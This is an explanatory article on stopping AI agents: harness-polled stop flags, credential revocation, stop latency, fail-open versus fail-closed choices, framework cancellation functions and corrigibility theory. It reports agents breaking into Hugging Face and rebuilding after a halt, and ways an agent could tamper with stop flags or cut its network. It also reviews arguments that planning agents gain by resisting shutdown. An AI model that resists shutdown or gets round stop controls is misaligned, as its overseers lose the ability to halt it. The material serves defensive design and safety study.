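# External pause and kill switches for AI agents: polling, expiring credentials and the problem of obedience

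## What an external stop signal is and where it can be checked

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop: the model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again. Coding assistants that edit files and run tests work this way, as do programs that issue refunds or switch the lamps in a house. An external stop signal is an instruction or condition, kept outside the model's reasoning, that is meant to pause or end this activity. Industry has long used such devices, including the red button beside a production line and the dead-man's control, which brakes a train when the driver lets go of it. Neither requires the machine to follow a written instruction. People can also try to stop an agent by writing to it, but this works only if the model reads the message and acts on it. Whether a stop needs the agent's cooperation depends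 mostly on where in the loop the check for it happens.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, then sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "list the files in this folder". If the model returns a tool call, the software performs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model returns a message with no tool call. Bolin notes that the agent can make hundreds of tool calls before it answers a user's message.

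Anthropic's documentation for its agent software describes a short run in which a user asks for a fix to the failing tests in one file. The model first calls for a test run, which reports three failures. It then reads the source file and the test file, edits the source, runs the tests again and reports success. An operator who wanted to prevent the edit would have had to stop the run after the second pass through the loop. Anthropic points out that a limit of two passes, set beforehand, would have prevented the edit.

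The harness is the software around the model. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) says that it builds each request, runs the tools, decides what the model may do without asking and stores the conversation. Joshi treats the model as untrusted and its reply as "a request, not a decision". *The Law of Stop*, by the legal scholar Perez (2026), bases its account of interruption on the same fact. When a model "sends" an email, it only outputs text asking for one, and a program with access to the account sends it. Output in which a model resists its own shutdown therefore has no effect until some program acts on it.

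An operator wants to stop effects, which are changes outside the agent, such as a sent email, a payment or a deleted file. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) defines the moment an effect happens as the commit point, after which the tool cannot take the action back by itself. Examples are the handover of an email for delivery and the request that captures a payment. A stop prevents the effect if it arrives before the commit point. After that, someone has to repair the damage, if it can be repaired.

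### Three places to check

A **model-read stop** is text in the prompt. The operator types "stop", or a server adds a notice to the output of the agent's next command. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) presents a standard notice of this kind, which a server can attach to a login banner, a database message or a command's output. The paper compares the notice to robots.txt, the file in which websites ask crawlers to stay away. The loop runs as before, with a few more lines for the model to read. The model may comply, overlook the notice or finish the job first.

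A **harness-polled stop** is a flag that the harness reads at set moments, regardless of what the model is planning. Developers choose how often the harness reads it, and Joshi describes two options. Checking once per pass through the loop adds little overhead, but a tool can still start after the flag is set. Checking before every tool start and every new model request prevents this. Anthropic's software lets developers add such a check as a hook, which is their own code that runs in the application before a tool call and can reject it.

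An **enforced stop** happens somewhere the agent cannot alter, usually at the service that receives the action, such as a code repository, payment processor or cloud platform, which refuses the request. The simplest way to enforce a stop is to revoke a credential, the password or digital key that lets a program use an account. Perez observes that this works whatever the model produces. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) goes further with a test system for groups of agents in which the agents never hold device credentials. Each action goes to a privileged program on the host, which checks the permission again at the moment of commit. A component that must admit every action before it takes effect is called a gate.

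People usually describe the harness and the service as "outside the reasoning loop", meaning that the check runs whether or not the model decides to make it. If a developer keeps a stop flag on a remote server and gives the model a tool for looking it up, the check is still inside the loop even though the flag is stored outside it, because the check runs only if the model calls the tool.

Munirathinam compared runs in which the model had to act on a halt notice with runs in which the harness did, and kept everything else the same. Six models worked on a mock task, and the notice appeared in the tool output. The models stopped on their own in 28 of 120 trials. When the harness scanned the same output for the notice and ended the loop, the run stopped in all 120. As Munirathinam says, the harness result follows from the design, so it is evidence that the code worked in live runs but not evidence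 of how the models behave.

An agent can sometimes tamper with a check that runs outside the model's reasoning. A coding agent can usually run shell commands on its machine, and the harness may well keep its settings there. Joshi lists a case, which he marks as unconfirmed, in which an agent program's own shell writes a more permissive value into the file that governs its permissions. An agent could change a stop flag in an ordinary file in the same way. A harness may also lack full control over some actions. Bolin notes that the sandbox in Codex covers only the built-in shell, and that tools from outside servers must enforce their own limits. A harness-polled stop therefore does not need the model's cooperation, but the harness must be intact and all the relevant actions must pass through it.

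### Messages, silence and unreadable signals

An agent can also be stopped when an expected signal fails to arrive. A lease is a permission that ends at a set time unless someone renews it, and a heartbeat is a regular message whose absence counts as a stop. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a large-scale version that the Center for a New American Security proposed in 2024, in which AI chips run only under a valid "operating license" and a lapse cuts off the computing power.

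During a network outage, an agent that waits for a stop message keeps working because the message cannot reach it. An agent whose permission needs renewal loses that permission, as does every healthy agent behind the same broken connection. An operator who stops an agent by declining to renew its permission also has to wait for the current term to run out.

An agent's designers have to decide in advance what it does when it cannot read the stop signal. A fail-closed agent halts, while a fail-open agent continues. Munirathinam's design uses both policies. Its parser is fail-closed and treats a garbled or unknown directive as a refusal. Its adapter for Kubernetes, software that manages clusters of servers, is fail-open, so that a fault in the adapter cannot block work across the whole cluster. Failing open is sensible for an advisory notice but a poor choice for a stop that people rely on.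 Stephen Bigelow's guide to kill switches for TechTarget instead recommends locking or restricting an agent used in business if it loses contact with the system that controls it.

### Pause, kill and stop latency

A pause halts activity but keeps the state so that the run can resume, while a kill ends the run. Zhan and colleagues' controls make this distinction between reversible holds on a task, its outgoing actions or a single queued event, and permanent revocations of permissions and credentials. A harness can also pause at a single tool call. In Anthropic's software, a hook can answer the call with "defer", which ends the current run of the loop and leaves that call for later. Operators expect much the same protection from either kind of stop. Khan states the expectation that no controlled effect executes between a pause and the human decision that follows, and that none lands after the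 caller has observed a cancellation.

Stop latency is the time from the decision to stop until the last effect lands. For one agent with a harness-polled stop it is at most

*d* + *w* + *r*,

where *d* is the time the signal needs to reach the harness, *w* the wait until the next check, and *r* the time that an action already under way still needs, provided that the action starts nothing else. With several agents, the slowest one determines the figure.

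The status on screen can be misleading about *r*. Joshi interrupted his own harness during a 30-second command. The harness immediately reported that the command had been "aborted before completion", but in all three trials the command kept running and completed its side effect about 30 seconds later. The delivery time *d* can also be longer than expected. In pilot runs by Zhan and colleagues, 99 percent of control commands were confirmed within 187 to 329 milliseconds, depending on the site, and the planners allowed 400. In the main runs, where commands queued in bursts, the corresponding figure at the busiest site reached 2,299 milliseconds. For some limits, the delay is measured in money. Anthropic's harness compares spending with the budget only after a model's response arrives, so a run can exceed its cap by the cost of that response, plus whatever its sub-agents spend before they stop.

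Stopping time is measured from the decision to stop, so it excludes the time people take to decide. Axios reports that under a procedure OpenAI adopted after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, staff must pause suspicious activity unless they identify it as a false alarm within 30 minutes. A half-hour review can be much longer than the time saved by a faster signal.

### What "external kill switch" means

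Authors use "kill switch" for quite different things. TechTarget's guide defines it as a control plane, which is separate management software that sits outside both the harness and the reasoning loop and can revoke credentials, cut connections and isolate the agent. In the terms above, that is an enforced stop. But the guide also counts spending limits as a type of kill switch, and in Anthropic's software the harness applies those, so a kill switch in the guide's sense can also sit inside the harness. The guide's claim that an agent with the option to ignore a stop will do so is too strong, because Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Munirathinam's six models, stopped by itself in all 20 of its trials on the mock task.

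Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, mean almost the reverse by "external". They call a switch internal if it changes the agent itself, including its system prompt, and external if it acts only through the agent's surroundings. This distinction makes sense for their defender, who faces someone else's agent and has no access to its model or harness. Their benchmark, KILLBENCH, tests an "External AI Kill Switch" made of text in a web page that a malicious agent is browsing. They acknowledge other external methods but test only text. However, a "stop" in the system prompt and a "stop" on a web page both depend on the model's compliance, so both are model-read stops. KILLBENCH delivers the text in every trial that gets far enough and measures whether the agent complies. Lee, Kim and Park present this as a test of corrigibility, an agent's disposition to accept correction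 and shutdown. They found that halting was probabilistic and depended strongly on the model.

Lawyers also use the term "kill switch". *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) uses "legal kill switch" to mean the withdrawal of an agent's authority by the person it acts for. This invalidates every credential derived from that authority, including those of sub-agents. The withdrawal also becomes an enforced stop once services check those credentials.

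### A running example

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to move its web shop to a new payment library. The agent divides the work among five sub-agents, A to E. Each runs its own loop and has two credentials, one for the code repository and one for the deployment service, which puts new versions onto the live servers. At noon, midway through the job, the operator sees that the parent agent has misread a configuration file and decides to stop everything.

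Stopping only the parent agent may achieve little. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that the agent may already have delegated work, scheduled an action or launched a program that runs independently. Zhan and colleagues measured this problem in a smart-home service where a planning agent had passed a corrupted schedule to an assistant. When they blocked the planner's output 15 seconds after the assistant began serving requests, there were still 13 wrong lamp commands per run, as many as when they did nothing. The Hugging Face case shows the same problem at a larger scale. By their account, OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the repository that its agents had turned into a message board, but within two days newly started agents had built another.

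In the example, the five sub-agents are at different points in their work when the operator decides to stop them. The table compares three ways to do this: a message to the parent, a flag that every harness checks before each tool call, and the revocation of both credentials.

| At noon | Message to the parent | Flag in every harness | Credentials revoked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A waits for the model's reply | Continues until the parent passes the message on and A complies | The reply arrives; no tool runs | A keeps working, but its next push fails |
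| B runs tests with eight minutes to go | Tests continue | Tests finish unless the harness kills the process | Tests finish, since they need neither credential |
| C is about to push code | The push probably lands | No push, if the flag is set before the check | The repository refuses the push |
| D has handed a release to the deployment service | The rollout continues | The rollout continues | The rollout continues unless the service also cancels accepted releases |
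| E has scheduled a database change for 12:30 | The change runs | The change runs if the scheduler is outside the harness | The change fails only if it needs a revoked credential at 12:30 |

If E's database change goes through, the stop latency of the whole job is at least half an hour, however quickly the other four stopped.

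## Polling a stop flag

To poll is to read a value at intervals and see whether it has changed. For a stop signal the value is a flag with three states (run, pause and stop), which an operator keeps outside the agent's process, for example in a small database. The harness reads the flag before every model call and every tool call:

```
check():
    repeat:
        state = read_flag(run_id)
        if state is RUN:  return
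        if state is STOP: record the reason and end the run
        wait 5 seconds            # PAUSE, or no readable answer

run_agent(task):
    history = [task]
    repeat:
        check()
        reply = call_model(history)
        if reply has no tool call: return reply
        for each tool_call in reply:
            check()
            add the result of run_tool(tool_call) to history
```

During a pause, `check()` does not return until the flag changes back to `run`, so the harness keeps the conversation in memory and resumes from the same point. A single check at the start of the task would miss any later stop. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends authorising every privileged action separately, especially after handoffs, delays and retries.

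A stop has to stay set until an authorised person clears it. The harness's key to the flag store should therefore be read-only, and a restarted harness should read the flag before it does anything else. Otherwise a restart can undo the stop. Joshi lists a case in which a marker from an earlier crash survives a deliberate stop, and the restarted harness continues work that a person had ended. He tags this case as believed rather than tested.

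*enclawed* (2026), a framework for hardening AI assistant software, builds similar rules into its session control. A session can switch between running and paused, but it can never leave the stopped state. Between actions, the agent's code calls a function named `checkpoint()`, which blocks while the session is paused and raises an error once the session is stopped. An action that is waiting for human approval when the stop arrives ends with the same error. This prevents a fault Joshi describes, in which a person clicks "Allow" on a request still on the screen after the stop and the action runs.

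### How long a stop can take

Reading a remote flag before every call adds a network trip to each. A harness can avoid this by keeping a local copy of the flag and refreshing it in the background, and the flag store may also serve reads from a cache. Both save time during normal work but delay a stop. Suppose the harness refreshes its copy every 5 seconds (*p*), the store's cache can be up to 10 seconds out of date (*c*), and the longest tool call takes 90 seconds (*L*).

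An operator sets the flag to stop at noon. The cache fetched its value a moment earlier, so it returns "run" until 12:00:10. The harness polls just before then, receives "run" again, and polls next just before 12:00:15. An instant before that second poll, the agent finishes a step, the check reads the old local copy, and a 90-second tool call begins. The next check comes at about 12:01:45. The worst case is therefore

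*p* + *c* + *L* = 5 + 10 + 90 = 105 seconds.

A model call in progress adds nothing to this figure, because its reply meets a check before any tool runs.

A watcher is a separate process that polls the same flag and kills the harness and the programs it started as soon as it reads "stop". It can act in the middle of a tool call, so its worst-case delay is *p* + *c* + *k*, where *k* is the time it takes to kill the processes. The table applies the same figures to four designs. Its first row assumes a 40-second model call followed by three consecutive 90-second tool calls.

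| Design | Worst case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Check once per pass through the loop | *p* + *c* + the whole pass | 325 seconds |
| Check before every model call and tool call | *p* + *c* + *L* | 105 seconds |
| The same, but each check reads the store directly | *c* + *L* | 100 seconds |
| Separate watcher | *p* + *c* + *k* | 15 seconds + *k* |

Faster polling helps little when tool calls are long. Polling every second instead of every five cuts the 105-second delay to 101 seconds, whereas limiting tool calls to 20 seconds cuts it to 35.

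The watcher stops the agent quickly by killing its process group, a set of processes that the operating system can end together. Joshi describes this as clean but says it leaves partial work. A database change may stop halfway, and it may be unclear whether a request took effect if it was sent just before the kill. A program that has detached itself from the group keeps running. One compromise is to give the harness a grace period to reach a check by itself, and to kill it only if it hasn't stopped by then. With a 5-second grace period, the worst case becomes 20 seconds plus *k*.

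In the web-shop migration, sub-agent B has eight minutes of tests left at noon. A check between steps ends its run at 12:08, while a watcher ends it by about 12:00:15, and interrupting a test run usually does no harm. The watcher may be no better than the check for sub-agent C, which is about to push code. If C reaches its check at 12:00:14, the local copy of the flag may still read "run", and the push can finish before the next poll.

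### Pushed signals

A server can push the stop over a connection that the harness or the watcher keeps open, instead of waiting for the next poll. This replaces *p* and *c* with the network delay, usually a fraction of a second, but it does not shorten a tool call. In the example, a harness that acts only between steps would still need slightly more than 90 seconds to stop. Pushing therefore helps most when a watcher receives the signal.

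A pushed message can also get lost. If a stop is sent while the connection is down, the harness misses it unless it reads the flag on reconnecting. Designers can use both methods, so that a push normally delivers the stop and polling limits the delay when the push fails.

The internet company Cloudflare can push a kill switch to its servers to turn off rules they apply to web traffic. On December 5, 2025, staff used it to turn off an internal testing tool (Cloudflare, 2025). The change went out at 08:47 and had reached the whole network by 08:48. Staff had used the switch several times before, but never on a rule that triggers a second set of rules. The software skipped the rule correctly, then crashed when it looked for the results the rule would have produced. The crash disrupted service for about 25 minutes for customers who account for about 28 percent of Cloudflare's web traffic. The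 same system delivered the repair within about a minute.

A harness can have the same kind of fault if the code that runs after a check expects a result from a tool call that the stop prevented. Cloudflare now releases most configuration changes in stages, which exposes such errors while they affect few customers. But releasing a stop in stages would leave some agents running after others had stopped. An operator who wants to stop all agents at once has to test the switch beforehand on every kind of action.

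Preparing a stop can take longer than delivering it. When a faulty policy check brought down much of Google Cloud in June 2025, engineers found the cause within 10 minutes. According to TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage*, the "red-button" that disabled the faulty part wasn't ready until about 25 minutes after the outage began, and its rollout was complete within 40. Operators can skip that preparation if every harness already polls a stop flag.

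### A kill switch consulted on every authorisation

A harness can also request permission from a central service before each action. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) describe such a system in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*. Their company, Aurite AI, runs it in a small number of private pilots. Before an agent sends an email, for instance, it submits an authorisation request over a connection that proves which program is calling. While handling that request, the service checks the action and its parameters against the customer's policy and also checks the kill switch. A stop therefore takes effect at the agent's next action, so the operator doesn't have to wait minutes for the agent's credentials to expire.

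Oswal and Cadeddu insist that this check be fast, since it runs on every request. If a run makes 300 tool calls, a 50-millisecond check adds 15 seconds, and a two-second check adds ten minutes. They also argue that "a kill switch which is slow is one operators hesitate to use". Developers are likely to cache the result of a slow check or call it less often, and either shortcut brings back the delay in stopping the agent that the central check was meant to remove. The controller in *enclawed* keeps its check fast by avoiding disk and network access. A remote flag can match that speed only if it is read from a local copy, which may be out of date.

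Besides the kill switch check, each action waits for a network round trip, a policy evaluation and a write to a permanent record. Oswal and Cadeddu consider checks inside the agent's own program simpler, faster and sufficient when the agent has a small, fixed set of actions, works within one organisation and never has to prove its conduct to an outsider.

The service checks the switch each time it authorises an action, so a stop does not interrupt an action it has already approved. A 90-second tool call authorised one second before the stop still runs to its end. A refusal also takes effect only if the harness enforces it. In the paper's example of sending an email, the decision returns to the agent, "which proceeds or does not". A faulty or altered harness that holds the key to the email account could send the message without requesting authorisation. The paper explains the design and reports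 its status, but it does not measure how quickly or reliably the switch stops agents.

A refusal can also lead an agent to make more attempts. Oswal and Cadeddu observe that an agent whose action the system cannot govern is the one that "retries hardest", and they designed their record of such attempts so that a looping agent could not fill it. On a stop, the harness should end the loop rather than pass the stop to the model as an ordinary tool error, because the model may respond to an error by repeating the call or looking for another tool that does the job.

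### When the flag store cannot be reached

A network fault can leave the harness without an answer from the flag store. Large internet services have good reasons to fail open in comparable situations. After its June 2025 outage, Google said it would rebuild the failed component to keep serving requests when one of its checks fails. Congdon (2025) calls this plan wise in *When Red Buttons Arent Enough*. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* describes a system that first falls back to the last configuration known to work, which the company calls "fail stale". If that configuration is unavailable, the system fails open or closed, depending on whether reduced service is better than none.

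This sequence works badly for a stop flag, because the last known value is nearly always "run". A harness that relies on it keeps running through the outage, just as a fail-open harness does. An age limit on the local copy fixes this and makes the flag behave much like a lease. For example, a harness might accept a copy for up to 60 seconds after the last successful read. If that read returned a value 10 seconds out of date, and a 90-second tool call starts just before the limit, the harness halts at most 160 seconds after the decision to stop.

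General-purpose feature flags, which let developers turn parts of a program on and off remotely, are designed to keep the program running. OpenFeature's *flag evaluation*, part of an open specification for such flags, states that flag code should never cause abnormal execution of the application, and it requires a failed lookup to return a default value supplied by the developer. If an agent checks a flag named `agent_may_run` and the lookup fails, a default of "true" lets the agent keep running (failing open), while a default of "false" stops it (failing closed).

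Oswal and Cadeddu defend failing closed. They argue that a control which fails open keeps its guarantees only while nothing is wrong, which is when they matter least. They acknowledge that, with failing closed, an outage of the control service stops every agent that depends on it, so the service must be as reliable as the most important of those agents. If the service is available 99.9 percent of the time, each fail-closed agent loses about 43 minutes of work a month.

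Failing open is also risky for agents because anyone who can cut the connection to the flag store can disable the stop, and an agent with a shell may be able to do so by changing its machine's network settings. A fail-closed agent gains nothing by cutting the connection, but an attacker who disrupts the store can halt every agent that polls it, much as they could by forging a stop signal. Agents that write to code repositories, databases or payment systems should normally fail closed. The pseudocode treats an unreadable flag as a pause, so a short outage delays the run but does not destroy it. A job that is dangerous to leave half finished, such as a database migration, needs its own safe stopping point.

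Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, offers administrators a similar choice for organisation-wide settings. PromptArmor's *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml* describes an option that makes the command-line program exit if it cannot fetch fresh settings at startup; without the option, the program starts anyway. According to Anthropic, running copies fetch new settings once an hour. These settings are not a stop flag and would make a poor one. According to Anthropic's *managed settings*, a rule that blocks outdated versions from starting does not end a session that is already running.

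A network fault can also prevent operators from setting the flag. Cloudflare protects its infrastructure with its own products, so an outage could cut staff off from the tools they needed to fix it. The company has built backup authorisation routes for 18 key services, and in April 2026 it rehearsed emergency access with more than 200 employees.

### What documented cancellation functions promise

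Agent frameworks come with functions that cancel a run. The documentation presents these functions mainly as a convenience for users who have closed a window, lost patience or changed their minds, and it offers correspondingly modest guarantees.

In Strands, a software kit for building agents, a program calls `agent.cancel()`, and the agent checks for that signal at fixed points. According to the Strands documentation, the Python version checks while the model's response is arriving and before tool execution. The TypeScript version also checks at the start of each pass through the agent loop and between tools that run one after the other. The documentation lists no check between tools for Python, so if a response contains several tool calls, a cancellation that arrives during the first may not prevent the rest. A TypeScript tool that is already running stops early only if its developer has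 written it to respond to the signal. Strands clears the signal when the current invocation ends, so the agent can be used again immediately. This suits a Stop button in a chat window, but a developer who wants a lasting stop has to keep a separate flag and read it before each new invocation.

CloudWeGo's *Agent Cancel and TurnLoop Quick Start* describes three ways to cancel an agent in Eino, a framework for the Go programming language. The caller can interrupt immediately, wait for the current model call to finish, or wait for the current tool calls to finish. A waiting cancellation may never take effect if a tool hangs, so the guide recommends a time limit, after which Eino interrupts immediately. The caller also finds out whether the cancellation worked as requested, timed out, or came after the agent had finished.

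By default, this cancellation reaches only the main agent. Developers must turn on an option to extend it to sub-agents, and the guide advises leaving that option off when in doubt. The opposite default makes more sense for a safety stop, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends passing an interruption of the parent down to its sub-agents. Eino's separate `Stop()` function, for agents that run continuously, reaches nested agents in its immediate and graceful modes, but when called without options it lets the current turn finish.

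Temporal, a system for running long jobs reliably, delivers cancellations through heartbeats, which are progress reports that a unit of work, called an activity, can send to the server at intervals. The server can reply to a heartbeat with a cancellation. Temporal's *Detecting Activity failures* states that an activity that sends no heartbeats cannot receive a cancellation. Amazon's Simple Workflow Service also delivers cancellations through heartbeats, and AWS notes that workers are not required to send heartbeats.

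The delay depends on how often the heartbeats reach the server. Temporal's *Long-Running Activity* gives the example of an activity that sends one every five minutes and so may receive a cancellation five minutes late. Sending them more often helps only up to a point, because the worker (the program that runs the activity) holds some back to reduce traffic. Between heartbeats it waits for 80 percent of the heartbeat timeout, or 30 seconds if the developer has set no timeout, up to a default maximum of 60 seconds. With a timeout of 30 seconds, an activity that reports every second may still receive its cancellation 24 seconds late.

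Temporal's *Activity Execution* explains that an activity's code can catch a cancellation and continue, and that nobody can send a second request. Temporal's *Activity Timeouts* adds that in the TypeScript version, the developer must opt in for the activity to notice cancellation. If heartbeats stop, the server marks the attempt as failed and, if the retry policy allows, starts another, unlike a system in which a missing heartbeat means stop. If the first worker has only lost its connection, two copies of the work may run for a time.

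All these functions depend on ordinary code responding correctly, such as a tool that watches for the signal. Even a framework's own pause can fail to stop some actions. Khan found parallel tool calls that went ahead while a run was waiting for approval.

### What polling assumes

Polling stops an agent only if the harness runs the check as written and acts on the result. Simple mistakes can prevent this. Oswal and Cadeddu report that one of their components, meant to verify records, verified nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready. The status display showed a component as healthy if there was no error, so a disconnected component looked the same as a working one. A stop check that has lost its connection to the flag can go unnoticed in the same way, because nothing visible changes until someone needs to stop the agent.

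The remedy is to stop test runs on purpose. Joshi's procedure triggers a stop in each phase of a run: before a model request, during the response, while a tool is working, while an approval is pending and during the wait before a retry. It then checks that no new tool or request has started and that no process is left over. He repeats the tests for the phases most prone to timing errors thirty times. One stop test of his harness failed once in ten grouped runs, and he did not find the cause.

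Tests of this kind cannot show that the check will still be in place during a real run. *Safe AI Evaluation* requires that agents be unable to modify the shutdown controls, and Perez holds that a stop must rest on controls the agent cannot alter, disable or circumvent. Checks inside the agent's own process do not meet this requirement. Oswal and Cadeddu call them the most common approach and structurally the weakest, because the same fault can disable both the agent and the check.

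Some protection is easy to add. The watcher can run under a different user account, and the harness's code and settings can be read-only for the account that runs the agent's shell commands. Without this separation, the stop works only if the model does not use its shell to tamper with it.

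## Why a planning agent may have reason to ignore a stop

An agent's goals may often give it a reason to tamper with a stop, even if it has no malice or survival instinct, though not every agent that can tamper will have one. An agent is less likely to finish almost any task if someone switches it off first. If it chooses plans by how well they serve its goal, it will tend to prefer those that keep it running. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a phrase from co-author Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

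The same reasoning applies to attempts to change an agent's goal. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes an agent that maximises one measure of success and learns that its programmers meant to give it another. The change would be a loss by the agent's current measure, so the agent has reason to prevent it, even if it understands what the programmers intended.

The argument applies only to agents that plan and have some means of resisting. Soares and colleagues grant that it is easy to make a simple program stop at the press of a button. The problem arises when an agent can consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button, manipulating the programmers or building new agents without buttons. A coding agent with a shell can at least try to disable the shutdown code. The theory also assumes that an agent has consistent goals and pursues them by maximising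 expected value, but developers do not build language models to that specification. The theory can identify designs that would give an agent reason to resist, but, as Lee and colleagues point out, it provides no way to measure whether a given model obeys a given signal.

Soares and colleagues set five conditions for an agent with a shutdown button. It should shut down when someone presses the button, not try to prevent a press, not try to cause one, build only sub-agents that also obey, and otherwise pursue its normal task. They knew of no design that met all five.

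### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied an agent that tries to do what is best for a human without being sure what that is. The agent has one action in mind and three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth zero. Or it can propose the action and wait, and the human then either allows it or switches the agent off. If *U* is the action's value to the human and π(*U*) is the probability that the human allows an action of that value, the agent's incentive to wait is

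Δ = E[π(*U*) · *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0),

which is the expected value of waiting minus that of the better alternative.

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. A human who never errs allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so waiting is worth 7. If the human errs at rate *e*, waiting is worth

7(1 − *e*) − 6*e* = 7 − 13*e*,

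and it beats acting as long as *e* is below 6/13, or about 0.46. The agent should therefore defer even to a rather poor judge. At an error rate of one half, the human's decision has no connection with the action's value, and waiting is worth only 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a press of that kind to a lightning strike.

"The Off-Switch Game" proves that an agent never loses by waiting for the decision of a human who never errs, and that it strictly gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. Without that uncertainty, it gains nothing by waiting. If the agent is certain that the action is worth 10, and the human wrongly stops it with probability *e*, it gets 10(1 − *e*) by waiting and 10 by acting. Sometimes ignoring the human is right, as in the paper's example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.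 But an agent that is wrongly certain resists correction for the same reason. Designers cannot simply make the agent as unsure as possible, because it then becomes useless, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from.

The original analysis assumed that the agent's belief about the action's value is bell-shaped and that the human errs mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) instead allows any belief and lets the human err at different rates on good and bad actions. In the example, waiting is worth 7(1 − *g*) − 6*b*, where *g* is the share of good actions that the human blocks and *b* the share of bad ones that the human allows. If the human approves everything, waiting is worth 1, the same as acting alone, so the agent gains nothing from a bypass. If the human blocks every bad action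 but also nine in ten good ones, waiting is worth only 0.7, and the agent does better by bypassing the human. In this model the agent therefore has reason to evade an overcautious operator but not a careless one. The agent relies on its own estimates of the human's error rates, which may be wrong.

Soares and colleagues had already objected to the idea that uncertainty makes an agent safe. They imagine an agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction, whose programmers expect to correct it by expressing their displeasure. The agent would be uncertain about what satisfies people, so it would investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would also resist being switched off, since that would stop it from drugging anyone. More uncertainty wouldn't help, because the mistake lies in how the agent resolves it. The off-switch game avoids the problem by assuming that the agent treats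 the human's decision as evidence about the action's true value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that this decision is also the only evidence in their model. With other sources available, an agent might disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself. They partly answer the worry that a well-informed agent stops deferring by noting that even an agent that knew a person's values exactly might lack some fact that the person has.

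### When the agent and the operator know different things

In the original game, the human has all the information the agent has, but operators of real agents rarely do. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) gave each side some private information and found that an agent can have reason to bypass the human even when the human shares its goal and is perfectly rational.

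In the paper's main example, a person wants some files deleted. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the agent knows whether the deletion script is the older or newer type. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the script has a payoff of zero.

| | Older script | Newer script |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
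| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the person has only the version number to go by. The person's best policy is then to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. The pair does better if the agent runs older scripts without asking and asks only about newer ones. The person then knows that any script the agent asks about is a newer one, and the average payoff rises to 7/4, higher than under any other pair of policies.

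Always waiting is an optimal policy for the agent if the human knows everything it knows, and an agent that knows everything the human knows never needs to wait. When each knows something the other doesn't, giving the human more information can make the agent wait less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the agent always asks if the person sees only the first digit, but if the person sees the full number, the best plan has the agent run one type of script without asking. Letting the agent send messages can also make it wait less, unless it can report everything it has observed.

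By definition, these policies produce the best result for the human as the model measures it. But Garber and colleagues point out that the payoffs in such a model may leave out part of what the human cares about, in which case a bypass that raises the payoff is still worrying. They do not know how often cases like theirs arise in practice. They also assume a single round in which asking the human does not lower the payoff. Questions to an operator usually take time, and even a modest penalty for waiting matters. If waiting lowers the payoff by 2 in the earlier example, the highest error rate at which the agent should still defer falls from 0.46 to 0.31.

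### Making the agent indifferent

Another approach adjusts what the agent gains or loses from a stop, without relying on the human's judgement. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) begins with an AI guarded by a person with a finger on a detonator. The threat achieves little if the AI can take control of the explosives or the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to whether the explosives go off.

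Soares and colleagues modeled an agent with a shutdown button. The agent acts, the programmers either press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. It receives its ordinary task value if the button is not pressed and a fixed reward for shutting down if it is. They proved that the agent will sacrifice some value to prevent a press if this reward is too low, and to cause one if it is too high.

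Suppose the task is worth 10 and there is a 50 percent chance that someone presses the stop button. The agent can lower that chance to 10 percent or raise it to 90 percent, but either change reduces the task's value by 1. In each row, the agent chooses the option with the highest figure.

| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Pay to make a press unlikely | Pay to make a press likely |
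|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | **8.5** | 4.5 |
| 10 | **10** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | **18.9** |

With a reward of 20, the agent might even cause harm deliberately to make the programmers press the button, a danger that Soares and colleagues point out. The agent behaves as wanted only in the middle row, where the reward equals the best result available without a press.

Getting this balance right is harder when the situation is changing. One formula, described in LessWrong's *Utility indifference*, adds an offset equal to the best expected result without a press minus the best expected result with one. Researchers now believe this version is flawed, following an argument by Yudkowsky and Fallenstein. The offset subtracts the best expected result under the shutdown goal, so anything that makes that result worse makes the offset larger.

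Indifference also gives an agent no reason to maintain the button. In the middle row, a broken button leaves the agent with 10, the same as a working one. A repair that takes 0.1 off that would leave it with 9.9, so it makes no repair. For the same reason, it won't build a stop check into a new sub-agent if doing so takes any effort. Soares and colleagues want a corrigible agent to repair a broken safety measure or at least report it. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) proposes a safety layer whose key parts the agent has an incentive to protect. Holtman proves that the layer works in a large set of "non-hostile universes" but warns that forces in a hostile one may be strong enough to break it.

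### Learning from interruptions

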